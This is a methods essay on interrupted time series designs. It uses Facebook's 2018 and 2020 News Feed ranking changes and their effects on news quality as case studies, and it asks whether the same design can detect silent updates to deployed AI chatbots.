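# Feed-ranking changes as natural experiments, and whether the same design can detect shifts after AI model updates

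## Feed changes, model updates and the interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is a research design for estimating the effect of an event with a known date when nobody ran an experiment. The researcher takes a measurement at regular intervals before and after the event, projects the earlier trend forward, and treats the gap between the projection and the later observations as the event's effect. Epidemiologists use the design to study smoking bans and new vaccines. Social scientists have used it to study online platforms, including Facebook after its 2018 change to how the News Feed ranked posts. The same reasoning could in principle apply to a chatbot. If a provider updates the system on a known day, records of its responses to users before and after that day might show whether the responses changed.

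### What can change in a feed and in an AI system

A ranked feed is a list of posts that software orders separately for each user. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described four elements of Facebook's version: the inventory of stories available to the user, the signals that can inform the ranking, predictions such as how likely the user is to comment on a story or share it with a friend, and a relevancy score for each story. Some such sorting is hard to avoid because, according to Facebook's parent company, Meta, most people have more content in their Feed than they could browse in one session. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first cuts the inventory to about 500 posts. Other processes reduce the spread of problematic material, and further models make the predictions. The system then sorts the posts by score,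 with some adjustment for variety so that several videos do not appear in a row. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, picks recommended posts from public content.

A ranking change is any change in this scoring and ordering. It can alter what people see even if their friends and publishers post exactly as before. Suppose a post's score were the chance of a click plus the chance of a comment. A news link with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment would score 0.21. A friend's photo with chances of 5% and 6% would score 0.11 and rank below it. If the company then multiplied the chance of a comment by five, the link would score 0.25 and the photo 0.35, so the photo would rank above the link.

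A deployed AI system has more parts that can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release by layer. At the model layer, the provider alters the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for instance by training the model further or storing the weights at lower precision. At the system layer, it can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives along with the user's request), adjust the filters that screen requests and answers, change what the system retrieves from outside sources, or change the routing, which decides which of several models handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model, as well as switches from one model to another partway through a session. A change at any layer counts as a model update if it can alter the answers. Users see only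 the answers, so a stricter filter and a retrained model may look the same to them.

Product names do not reliably identify the model that is running. The identifier deepseek-chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers to programmers, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Other changes are never publicly documented, and these are the "silent updates" in Abraham and Bucknall's title.

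The inference also differs between feeds and chatbots because a feed selects from posts that already exist, while a chatbot composes an answer to a particular request. With good enough data, a researcher can compare the posts a feed user saw with the posts that were available. A chatbot's answers change when the requests change, even if every layer of the system stays fixed.

### Natural experiments

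A company can measure the effect of its own changes directly by giving a random group of users the new version and the rest the old one. Malik and Pfeffer (2016) point out in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* that outside researchers have no access to these tests or their results. Outside researchers must rely on natural experiments, in which they treat a change they did not assign as if it were an experimental treatment.

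Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) set out the current British guidance on the method in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*. They define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. For example, Scotland introduced a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, and researchers evaluated it by comparing trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions there with trends in England. Some authors prefer a narrower definition, under which the event must have sorted people as if at random. Craig and colleagues reject it because "as if at random" is hard to define precisely and covers only one end of the range of usable cases. Their broader definition includes more studies, but researchers then have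 to do more to show that the exposed and unexposed groups were comparable to begin with.

When a ranking change or model update reaches everyone at once, there is no unexposed group, so researchers can only compare the same service before and after the change. An interrupted time series suits this situation because it needs only an aggregate measurement taken on many occasions, with no control group. However, the effects of anything else that happened on or near the same date can be mistaken for effects of the change.

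Malik and Pfeffer made early use of platform changes in this way. One of their datasets recorded friendship links among Facebook users in New Orleans before and after 26 March 2008, when Facebook introduced People You May Know, a feature that suggests new friends. Users in the data had been adding about 314 links a day. Malik and Pfeffer's main estimates of the increase ranged from 201 to 319 links a day, depending on how wide a window around the launch date they used. Each new link had completed about six triangles of mutual friends on average before the launch, and completed nearly four more afterwards.

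Their other dataset held film ratings from Netflix, where the average rating rose by about 0.12 on a five-point scale in March 2004. Malik and Pfeffer could find no public record of a change then, and Netflix did not answer their enquiry. Both breaks are easy to see on a chart, but the Facebook one is much better evidence of a platform change because its date and cause are known from sources outside the series. The main evidence of a change at Netflix is the jump itself.

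### The regression model

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, call the projected trend the counterfactual: the course the series would have taken, given its earlier trend, had the event not happened. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Over 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute coronary events came out about 11% lower after the ban than the earlier trend implied. The usual tool for such a calculation is segmented regression, which fits straight lines to successive stretches of a series and lets the level or the slope change where they meet. With one event the model is

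Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T)·D_t + e_t

and its terms have these meanings:

- Y_t is the measurement in period t, for example the percentage of a chatbot's answers in week t that cite a news source.
- t counts periods from the start of the series, and T is the period in which the event happens.
- D_t is a switch, equal to 0 before T and to 1 from T onwards.
- b0 is the level of the series at t = 0.
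- b1 is the old trend, the change per period before the event.
- b2 is the jump in level at T.
- b3 is the change in slope, or how much more (or less) the series moves per period after the event than it did before.
- e_t is the error, meaning whatever else moved the measurement in period t.

The first two terms, b0 + b1·t, give the counterfactual. The estimated effect at the event is b2, and k periods later it is b2 + b3·k.

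A small example shows why the regression needs trend terms. A weekly rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. An update at week 20 adds 3 points and leaves the slope unchanged. The rate averages 10.95% over weeks 0 to 19 and 15.95% over weeks 20 to 39, so a plain before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 5 points. The regression extends the old trend to week 20, which gives 12%, and subtracts that from the new level of 15% to get 3 points. The other 2 points come from the old trend, because the midpoints of the two windows are 20 weeks apart. More data would make the plain comparison worse, giving 7 points with 40 weeks on each side. If the rate had been falling by 0.15 points a week instead, the comparison over the original 40 weeks would show no effect.

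The 2016 tutorial printed the model without the subtraction in (t − T). Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) restored it in a corrigendum because leaving it out invites a misreading of the coefficients. Without the subtraction, the fitted lines are the same, but b2 becomes the gap between them at week 0 instead of at the event. If the update in the example had also steepened the slope by 0.15 points a week, b2 would be zero in the uncorrected model despite a jump of 3 points at the event.

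Researchers also have to decide whether to look for a jump, a change of slope, or both, and whether to expect a delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist on making that choice before looking at the outcome, based on knowledge of how the event should work, because researchers who choose a model to fit the data will tend to mistake random fluctuation for an effect. In the Italian case, earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, so the analysts expected an immediate drop. Changes to feeds and AI systems could produce more than one kind of effect. A new system prompt can affect the next answer, which suggests a jump. A staged rollout will produce a gradual change, and so may users who take weeks to change their habits.

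### Correlated errors

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, gives reliable standard errors only if each period's error is independent of the others. In weekly data, the errors seldom are. A long-running news story or a school holiday can raise a measurement for several weeks, and because the model has no term for it, the increase shows up as several neighbouring errors with the same sign. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. The simplest description of it is e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t, where each error carries over a fraction ρ of the previous one and w_t is independent noise.

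Correlated weekly readings carry less information than the same number of independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, twenty weekly readings estimate an average about as precisely as seven independent readings would. Ordinary least squares treats all twenty as independent, so its standard errors are too small, its confidence intervals are too narrow, and routine fluctuation can be mistaken for an effect.

In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) tested how autocorrelation affects these estimates by simulating 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of effect size, series length and autocorrelation. The estimates of b2 and b3 were right on average in every combination, but most methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. For ordinary least squares, this shortfall grew as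 autocorrelated series got longer. Analysts also can't rely on a test to detect the autocorrelation. In series of 48 points with ρ at 0.2, the widely used Durbin-Watson test detected it in 7% of the simulations.

In real data, the way an analysis handles autocorrelation can change its conclusion. In *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) re-analysed 155 months of hospital admissions for childhood pneumonia in Kenya, before and after the country introduced a pneumococcal vaccine. Ordinary least squares estimated a reduction of 27.0%, with an interval from 11.5% to 39.8%. The Prais-Winsten method, which estimates ρ and transforms the data to remove the correlation, gave a similar reduction of 26.4%, but its interval ran from −2.2% to 47.0%, which includes no effect. Two other corrections gave intervals that stayed above zero, and Bottomley and colleagues do not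 think it obvious which of the three corrections is most appropriate.

The Kenyan series is not unusual. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, applied six methods to 190 published series. Depending on the pair, two methods led to different conclusions about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases. They encourage researchers to name their method in advance. A break in feed or chatbot data that only just reaches significance under ordinary least squares therefore deserves little weight.

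### Three kinds of drift

A sound estimate of b2 establishes that the series jumped, but a digital record can jump for several reasons. The sociologist Matthew Salganik sorts them into three kinds in "Drifting", section 2.3.7 of *Bit by Bit*, his textbook on social research with digital data. Population drift is a change in who uses a system. During the 2012 US presidential election, for example, the share of political tweets that women wrote varied from day to day, so an apparent change of mood on Twitter could have been a change in who was tweeting. Behavioural drift is a change in how people use the system. During the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey, people largely stopped using the protest hashtags once everyone knew the topic, so a researcher counting hashtags would have seen the discussion fade while the protests intensified. System drift is a change in the system itself, as when Facebook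 raised the length limit on status updates.

Salganik writes for people who want to learn about society from such records, and all three kinds of drift make that harder. He quotes the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". A study of a ranking change or a model update, however, is trying to detect system drift, and the other two kinds are rival explanations of the same jump. If a chatbot's answers grow longer in September, the provider may have updated it, many students may have started using it for essay questions, or existing users may have learned to ask for more detail.

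The update can also affect the other possible causes of a shift. People who notice that a new version writes better code will send it more coding requests, and a series of averages cannot separate this drift in user behaviour from the change in how the system answers a given request.

### Five conditions

Reading a break as the effect of a ranking change or model update depends on five conditions:

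1. Researchers know the date independently of the outcome. It comes from an announcement, a changelog or the company, and nobody chose it because the series jumped there.
2. The series measures what users receive, and measures it in the same way throughout.
3. Users and their requests stay stable, or the analyst adjusts for how they changed.
4. Nothing else that affects the outcome changed at that time.
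5. Without the change, the old trend would have continued.

Some of these are easier to check than others. The date of a change is on record when a company publishes it, but some systems change too often to have a single T to put into the regression. According to Meta's *Facebook Search AI system*, the models behind Facebook's search results and their input signals "change frequently". Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn about changes in data collection that coincide with the event, since a new way of counting produces a jump just as a real effect does.

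Researchers can sometimes check stable membership directly. In the Netflix data, an influx of generous new raters could have explained the higher average. Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won the company's prize for predicting ratings, ruled this out by showing that the shift also appeared among people who rated films both before and after it.

Coinciding events are harder to rule out, because the analyst has to think of them first. In Italy, a new blood test for heart damage had been spreading through hospitals since 2000, and it could have changed how many coronary events doctors recorded, regardless of any change in smoking. A comparison series can expose some of these coincidences if the same outside events affect it but the change under study does not. No one can prove that the earlier trend would have continued without the change, and Malik and Pfeffer state explicitly that they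 assume it would have. A long, steady trend before the change makes the assumption more plausible. Adding older data does not always help, though, because if the trend shifted years ago, data from before the shift are a poor guide to where the series was heading when the change came.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting all five. It examines petitions on Change.org, which in 2023 added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Company staff confirmed the launch dates. For eleven weeks, users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access while Australians had none, so the researchers could compare the change in those three countries with the change in Australia, a design called difference-in-differences. The tool's model and prompt stayed the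 same throughout. The median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110, relative to the Australian trend, and writers who had posted petitions both before and after the launch showed the same pattern.

That study examines the introduction of a tool, which is a larger and cleaner event than an update to one already in use. The closest it comes to examining an update is the 26 weeks before the full launch, when Change.org was testing the tool and trying different prompts. The estimated effects on petition style spiked during those weeks, which Corpus and colleagues attribute to the prompt experiments. However, they excluded all 26 weeks from their main estimates because they did not know which users had the tool, or how many.

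## The 2018 News Feed changes set against news quality

Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 affected far more people than Change.org's writing tool, but it is harder to study. Outside researchers had no comparison country like Australia and no single launch day. The best records they could get were monthly totals that began only a year before the change.

### Meaningful social interactions

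Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told users that over the next few months the News Feed would prioritise posts that start conversations, and would favour friends and family over public content. Because space is limited, people would see fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most visibility. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), a Reuters story from the same day, described the announcement as the start of a series of changes. Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more value from it. By 31 January, Fortune (2018) had reported that changes to the feed had cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%.

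Facebook also wanted the new ranking to reverse a decline in user activity, a motive it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were writing fewer original posts. Facebook's teams suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem but, according to a 2020 memo, "never really figured out why metrics declined".

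Its central metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on other internal notes, describes a decision in November 2017 and a first version ready in just over a month. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It combined their answers with experiments and existing user data to settle on points for each kind of interaction in the first half of 2018:

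| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger would count for 9 points. Hagey and Horwitz report much the same scale, but list an RSVP at 30 points.

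The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together how these points entered the ranking. According to Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the score of a post for a given user was roughly

score = a · (w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + …)

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the user will interact with the post in a particular way, each *w* is the weight of that interaction, and *a* adjusts for how close the user is to the person who posted. With the weights above, a 2% chance of a long comment adds as much to the score as a 60% chance of a like.

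Parts of the 2018 change were already in place before that year. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had long considered likes, comments and shares. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, date the fivefold weight on emoji reactions to 2017. Facebook also ran three tests of the new scale on subsets of users before the launch. Data from the months before January 2018 therefore already reflect parts of the new ranking.

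### The URL dataset and two measures of quality

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) examines Americans' news consumption over this period using the Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Dataset, which the company released for academic research. The dataset covers web addresses that people shared publicly at least about 100 times. For each address and month, it counts views, clicks, likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions. It splits the American counts into five groups of users, from most liberal to most conservative by Facebook's estimate, plus a group that Facebook could not place. For a time the dataset omitted American users in that last group, an error that came to light in 2021. Facebook adds random noise to every count to protect privacy, and does not disclose how many people each count represents.

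Fraxanet and colleagues started with the 2,629 most-viewed web domains, which drew more than 80% of all clicks on URLs in the American data. They kept the 1,231 that had both a quality rating and a score for political leaning. These supplied about 6.3 million URLs between January 2017 and December 2020. The rest of the dataset formed a second group of 268,821 domains with 5.2 million URLs, many of them shops, entertainment sites and the like.

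The quality ratings run from 0 to 1 and combine six sets of expert judgements, including those of the company NewsGuard. They cover factual accuracy, transparency, editorial standards and how often an outlet has published false or misleading material. An outlet may have a low rating because it spreads falsehoods or because it lacks transparency.

From these ratings the study builds two monthly measures. The average quality of a group's news clicks is

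Q = Σ q(u)·C(u) / Σ C(u)

and the share of clicks that goes to low-rated domains is

P_low = Σ C(u)·[q(u) ≤ 0.6] / Σ C(u)

In both formulas, u runs over the month's news URLs, q(u) is the rating of the domain that published the URL, and C(u) is the number of clicks on it. The square bracket equals 1 if the rating is 0.6 or lower and 0 otherwise. Fraxanet and colleagues prefer clicks to views because people may scroll past a post that counts as viewed. But clicks depend on users' choices as well as the feed, so neither formula measures exposure directly.

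Suppose three domains with ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 receive 500, 300 and 200 clicks. Average quality is 0.72 and the low-rated share is 20%. If the lowest-rated domain then loses 150 clicks and nothing else changes, average quality rises to 0.79 and the low-rated share falls to 6%. Both measures improve even though the higher-rated domains receive no more clicks than before.

Each domain also keeps the same rating for all four years, so the measures change only when clicks move between domains. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's researchers found that publishers were responding to the new ranking by turning towards outrage and sensationalism. If an outlet did so but kept its share of clicks, neither measure would change.

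### What happened to engagement and quality

To date the shifts in engagement, Fraxanet and colleagues fitted a segmented regression to each monthly series, such as views, clicks or comments, using software to find the break dates that gave the best fit. Most series had two breaks, but at slightly different times, so the researchers grouped the breaks into "change regions", periods of months in which several series changed trend.

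Engagement with news fell steadily until the end of 2017. It then rose until the first quarter of 2020, when it abruptly began to fall again.

The low-rated share of clicks moved between about 20% and 30% over the four years. It dropped suddenly in March 2018, rebounded quickly, then drifted down until early 2020. After another sudden drop in March 2020, it rebounded even more steeply to about 30%, roughly its early 2017 level. Average quality improved briefly in every political group around each change, then declined sharply. Conservative-leaning users accounted for most of both rebounds. After the 2020 change, average quality returned to its earlier, lower level among these users but stayed higher than before among liberal-leaning users.

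The study also tracks an "ideology gap", the difference in average political leaning between the news conservatives clicked on and the news liberals clicked on. This gap narrowed gradually except around the two changes. It widened sharply in 2020, when conservatives moved towards outlets further right.

The 2018 drop in clicks on low-rated domains was concentrated among those rated around 0.28. In 2020, clicks fell across low-rated domains, and the rebound came mainly from those rated around 0.38. An earlier version of the study, *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024), lists clicks for the ten most-clicked domains in the 0.28 band in August to October 2017 and in March to May 2018. Their combined clicks fell from about 2.7 billion to 0.5 billion. Littlethings.com alone fell from 1.5 billion to 31 million, which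 accounts for two-thirds of that decline.

LittleThings, a publisher of feel-good stories and videos, got about three times as many clicks from Facebook users as the New York Times in late 2017. It closed in late February 2018. According to Digiday's *LittleThings shuts down, a casualty of Facebook news feed change*, the company blamed the new ranking for the loss of 75% of its organic (unpaid) reach. Its clicks in the URL dataset fell by 98%, so the closure itself probably accounts for part of the drop in March. In a staff memo quoted by Nieman Lab, its executives also recalled "large setbacks in August 2017", before Facebook had decided on MSI.

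If the executives were right about the cause, the closure was an indirect effect of the ranking change, and it altered which stories existed to be ranked. A researcher who wants to measure the total effect on people's news diets should include the closure, while one who wants to know which of the available stories the new ranking favoured should exclude it. Counting the disappearance of a feel-good site as a fall in misinformation is also questionable, even though the site's rating of 0.25 is well below the threshold.

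Other sites besides LittleThings lost traffic. CJR's *Another news site that relied on Facebook shuts down* (2018) reported in early March that Rare, a conservative site with 2.3 million Facebook fans, would close at the end of the month after its traffic collapsed. Breitbart survived but lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to Comscore figures cited by Hagey and Horwitz. Its clicks in the URL dataset fell by the same percentage between late 2017 and spring 2018. The periods and measures differ, so the exact match is partly luck, but it offers some reassurance that the dataset picks up real losses.

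### Improvement or decline

News quality got better or worse after each change depending on which months one compares. The table below uses invented readings that follow the reported pattern. For the 2018 change, the low-rated share falls from 28% in December 2017 to 20% in March 2018, then rises to 25% in August. For the 2020 change, it falls from 24% in February to 20% in March, then rises to 30% in August.

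| Months compared | Change in low-rated share | Apparent effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 and March 2018 | −8 points | Better |
| March and August 2018 | +5 points | Worse |
| December 2017 and August 2018 | −3 points | Better |
| February and March 2020 | −4 points | Better |
| March and August 2020 | +10 points | Worse |
| February and August 2020 | +6 points | Worse |

The study has the same ambiguity. According to its abstract, news quality declined at both shifts, which fairly describes the rebounds, but the results also include two abrupt falls in the low-rated share. The 2024 version compares individual domains in late 2017 and spring 2018, and nine of the ten domains in the worst-hit band lost clicks between those dates.

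The choice between these windows depends on how the ranking change is expected to work. A new ranking immediately changes what people see, which favours comparing the months on either side of the launch. But publishers and users may take much longer to adapt, which favours a later comparison. Even the early comparison is awkward here, because Facebook had said the updates would take a few months, and March 2018 may fall in the middle of them. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding what shape of effect to expect before looking at the outcome, which would have helped here. Fraxanet and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and exploratory, and did not commit to a window in advance.

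### How far the design supports a causal reading

Fraxanet and colleagues estimated the breaks from engagement and matched them to reported ranking changes, whereas a standard interrupted time series starts from a known date. They then examined quality around the same time but did not fit the interrupted time series model to it, so the study has no estimates or confidence intervals of b2 or b3 for quality, the outcome that matters most.

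The lines they fitted to engagement were also continuous, so each segment starts where the previous one ends. Such a model can represent a change of slope (b3) but not a sudden jump (b2). This is reasonable for a long fall that turns into a long rise, but a one-month drop like the one in the low-rated share would mostly end up in the error term.

The study reports very narrow uncertainty intervals for its averages, around 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. These show that Facebook's privacy noise hardly affects totals built from so many clicks, but they don't show whether the averages would have moved without the ranking change.

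The dates also match only loosely. In the 2024 version, the comparison months on either side place the first change region somewhere between the end of October 2017 and the beginning of March 2018. That period includes the decision to adopt MSI, its pre-launch tests, the announcement and the first weeks of the new ranking. It also includes a separate announcement in January 2018 that Facebook would favour news sources its users trusted, which could have affected quality directly.

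The record before the change is also short, with only twelve monthly observations before January 2018. Each calendar month appears once, so a seasonal dip in December can't be distinguished from a continuing decline. Twelve observations also produce a poor forecast. If the low-rated share varied around a straight trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and independent monthly errors, a trend fitted to 2017 and extended to December 2018 would have a 95% interval of about ±6.6 points. That 13-point interval is wider than the whole range in which the share moved over four years. With four years of earlier data, the interval would be about ±1.6 points. Autocorrelation would widen both intervals.

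Facebook made the change because engagement had been falling, which creates a separate bias. Engagement often recovers somewhat after a low point whatever the company does, because part of the decline was temporary. Facebook could not explain the 2017 decline, so it is hard to say how much of it was temporary.

The company's internal tests are a reason to doubt that MSI alone reversed the decline in the series. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the "free fall" in comments but not reversed it. Metz cites a more favourable note from November 2019, which credited MSI with increases in likes and comments between users throughout 2018. Both accounts concern Facebook as a whole, and comments on American news links could have behaved differently. Still, factors other than the ranking could have contributed to the rise in the URL dataset.

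Views of URLs outside the news sample followed much the same path, although the early decline was weaker and the later rise more sudden. Fraxanet and colleagues conclude that the breaks were platform-wide. This counts against explanations that apply only to news, such as readers losing interest in politics after the 2016 election. It does not show that the ranking change caused the breaks, because a change in how many people used Facebook, or how often, would also have affected both groups of URLs. The other URLs cannot serve as a comparison series either, since the new ranking applied to them too.

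The rise in news views is a little surprising because Facebook had promised less content from publishers. It may have happened because friends also share news links, and the new ranking favoured friends' posts. The losses were uneven. Between late 2017 and spring 2018, clicks on the New York Times barely changed and clicks on CNN rose by about a fifth, while clicks on several low-rated sites fell almost to zero.

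The evidence for 2020 is weaker still. Fraxanet and colleagues could not date the second ranking change precisely. They chose March as the most likely month but could not exclude February or April. It is also unclear whether there was a single change. Hagey and Horwitz describe a spring 2020 change in which Facebook reduced "downstream MSI" for civic and health information. Downstream MSI was a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share as they passed down a chain of reshares. Zuckerberg resisted extending the change if it reduced engagement. Narayanan describes a cut in the general weight on reshares. Metz reports that Facebook altered MSI many times after its launch, including in early and late 2020.

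The pandemic had also begun to change what news people wanted. A rush to established outlets for information about the virus could have lowered the low-rated share in March 2020 even without a ranking change, and the spread of dubious claims about the virus could have raised it again afterwards. The monthly data cannot separate these possible effects from that of a ranking change in the same spring.

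Fraxanet and colleagues write that their analysis cannot determine how much the ranking or outside events contributed to the breaks, and they name the pandemic, the 2018 midterm elections and the 2020 presidential election as possible influences. They also warn that a small group of very active users could be behind some of the trends. Engagement totals without user numbers cannot rule this out. Their evidence is good enough to show that Americans' engagement with news links changed course twice and that the mix of sources shifted at about the same times, but not how much of either change the ranking caused.

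### The feedback-loop explanation

Fraxanet and colleagues suggest a mechanism by which the 2018 change could have lowered news quality. It starts from the finding that, over the four years of data taken together, users at both political extremes commented, liked and reacted with "haha" or "angry" more per post viewed than users in the centre. Plotted from left to right, the rates form a U that is steepest for angry reactions, next steepest for comments and shallowest for shares. Strongly conservative users also clicked on low-rated domains more than any other group.

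Together, these patterns could produce a feedback loop. Giving comments more weight ranks posts higher if they are likely to attract comments. The most politically extreme users comment the most, so the posts they favour rise in everyone's feed. Some of those posts come from low-rated sources. As more people see them, they attract more comments and rise further.

Company research supports one link in this chain. Metz describes a November 2018 memo in which a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The pattern also held when the researcher examined 13 other popular publishers and domains. In surveys that Facebook ran in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

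The loop fits the direction of events in 2018 reasonably well. Facebook raised the reward for comments, engagement went up, and the low-rated share rose from its March low. But the loop does not explain the earlier drop in that share. Facebook's cut in publisher content and the collapse of sites such as LittleThings are better candidates. The loop also fits poorly with the share's slow decline between the 2018 rebound and early 2020. A self-reinforcing loop should have kept pushing the share up while comments carried so much weight, unless something else was holding it down.

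In 2020, Facebook reduced the reward for engagement and engagement fell, but the low-rated share jumped and the ideology gap widened. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that cutting the weight on reshares while keeping it high for comments made comments relatively more important. Commenting is more concentrated at the extremes than resharing, so the cut could have favoured extreme content.

Cutting the weight on reshares can move a divisive post above a useful one. For example, per thousand views, a divisive post might draw 10 long comments and 10 reshares with added text, while a useful one draws 5 such comments and 20 such reshares. With 30 points for each, as in 2018, the divisive post scores 600 and the useful one 750. Narayanan reports that Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. If comments stayed at 30, the divisive post would then score 315 and the useful one 180. With other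 numbers, the cut would do what Facebook wanted, because a divisive post that spread mainly through reshares would lose most of its score.

Fraxanet and colleagues call the idea "not inconceivable" and say that testing it would take more detailed information than they had. It is hard to test partly because the explanation now attributes lower quality to opposite changes, with Facebook rewarding engagement more in 2018 and one kind of engagement less in 2020. Researchers would need the weights in force each month and a record of which posts each weight moved up or down. Narayanan, who independently suspected the same about the 2020 cut, thinks that only further leaks of internal documents could confirm it.

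## When the date of a change is estimated from the data

Fraxanet and colleagues found breaks in Facebook engagement and then looked for ranking changes around the same dates. Researchers who work in this order give up the first of the five conditions, a date that comes from outside the series. They often have little choice, because companies announce changes vaguely or not at all. But a break at an estimated date has to pass a stricter statistical test than a break at a known one, and finding an announcement close to that date may prove very little.

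### Two directions of inference

An interrupted time series analysis starts from a given date, whereas changepoint detection uses software to find the moments when the level or slope of a series seems to change. The researcher then asks what happened at those moments. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, distinguishes testing whether a series broke at some unknown time from estimating when it broke. The data can show clearly that a series is unstable and still give only a rough estimate of the date.

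Using the same series to choose the date of a change and to estimate its effect causes problems. Random fluctuation makes some weeks look like the start of a jump, and a search selects the most striking one. If the researcher then enters that week as T in a segmented regression, the usual standard error does not account for the other weeks that could have been selected. The estimate of b2 also tends to be too large, because the date was chosen partly on the basis of random fluctuation.

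### A higher bar for a search

A test for a change at a known date is called a Chow test, according to the help page of Estima, a software company. In the simplest case, the researcher divides the estimated change by its standard error and squares the result. If nothing changed, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in 5% of long series, so 3.84 is the 5% critical value.

When the date is unknown, the researcher calculates the statistic at every candidate date and keeps the largest. The idea, as the manual for the statistics program Stata explains, is to compare that maximum with the one expected if there were no break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the maximum tends to be when there is no break. The usual theory does not apply because a stable series has no true break date for the estimate to approach.

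For a change in one parameter, when the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the corrected table in Andrews (2003) gives a simulated 5% critical value of 8.68. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated it more exactly as 8.86. An estimated jump therefore has to be about three standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of two. For a change in two parameters, the critical value is 11.87, compared with 5.99 when the date is known. Regressions with a time trend need their own tables, but their critical values are higher for the same reason.

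A researcher who searched for the date and still used 3.84 would find a "significant" break in about 40% of long series in which nothing had changed. If the search covers only the middle fifth of the series, Andrews's critical value falls to 6.40, so a provider's statement that it updated a system "in May" is useful even if it doesn't give the day.

Another remedy is to estimate the date from one set of data and measure the effect in another, such as a different group of news outlets or the answers to a fixed set of prompts. This works only if the two sets do not share random fluctuations. Different news outlets often share them because they cover the same events.

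### Eleven breaks in reactions to news

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, estimated dates over a much longer period than Fraxanet and colleagues. They collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations, from January 2016 to February 2025, and 7.9 billion user reactions. To keep the largest outlets from dominating, they measured each outlet's reactions relative to its own average, then averaged the results by week. They ran a changepoint program on these averages and on a measure of how much reactions varied. The program uses random draws, so they ran it 1,000 times and combined the results.

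Talaga and colleagues had sensible reasons for not starting from announced dates. Facebook may announce a change well before or after it reaches users, and users may take time to adjust. The company had also announced nearly 400 changes, too many to test separately, and the researchers did not want to rely on its descriptions to decide which ones mattered.

The program found 11 breaks. The table gives each estimated date, the interval of likely dates around it, and the events the study names as the most likely causes.

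| Estimated date | Interval | Matched events |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2016 | 6 June to 14 August | Presidential election, 8 November 2016 |
| 6 March 2017 | 20 February to 7 May | Trump inauguration, 20 January 2017 |
| 19 March 2018 | 5 February to 22 April | News Feed change favouring friends, 11 January 2018 |
| 13 April 2020 | 16 March to 24 May | Presidential election, 3 November 2020 |
| 1 March 2021 | 15 February to 2 May | Biden inauguration, 20 January 2021; first tests of showing less news, 10 February 2021 |
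| 26 July 2021 | 21 June to 29 August | Wider tests, 31 August 2021 |
| 11 April 2022 | 14 March to 22 May | Extension to more users, 24 May 2022; to all users, 24 July 2022 |
| 31 October 2022 | 12 September to 27 November | None |
| 26 June 2023 | 22 May to 6 August | Further reduction of news, 20 April 2023; news ban in Canada, 1 August 2023 |
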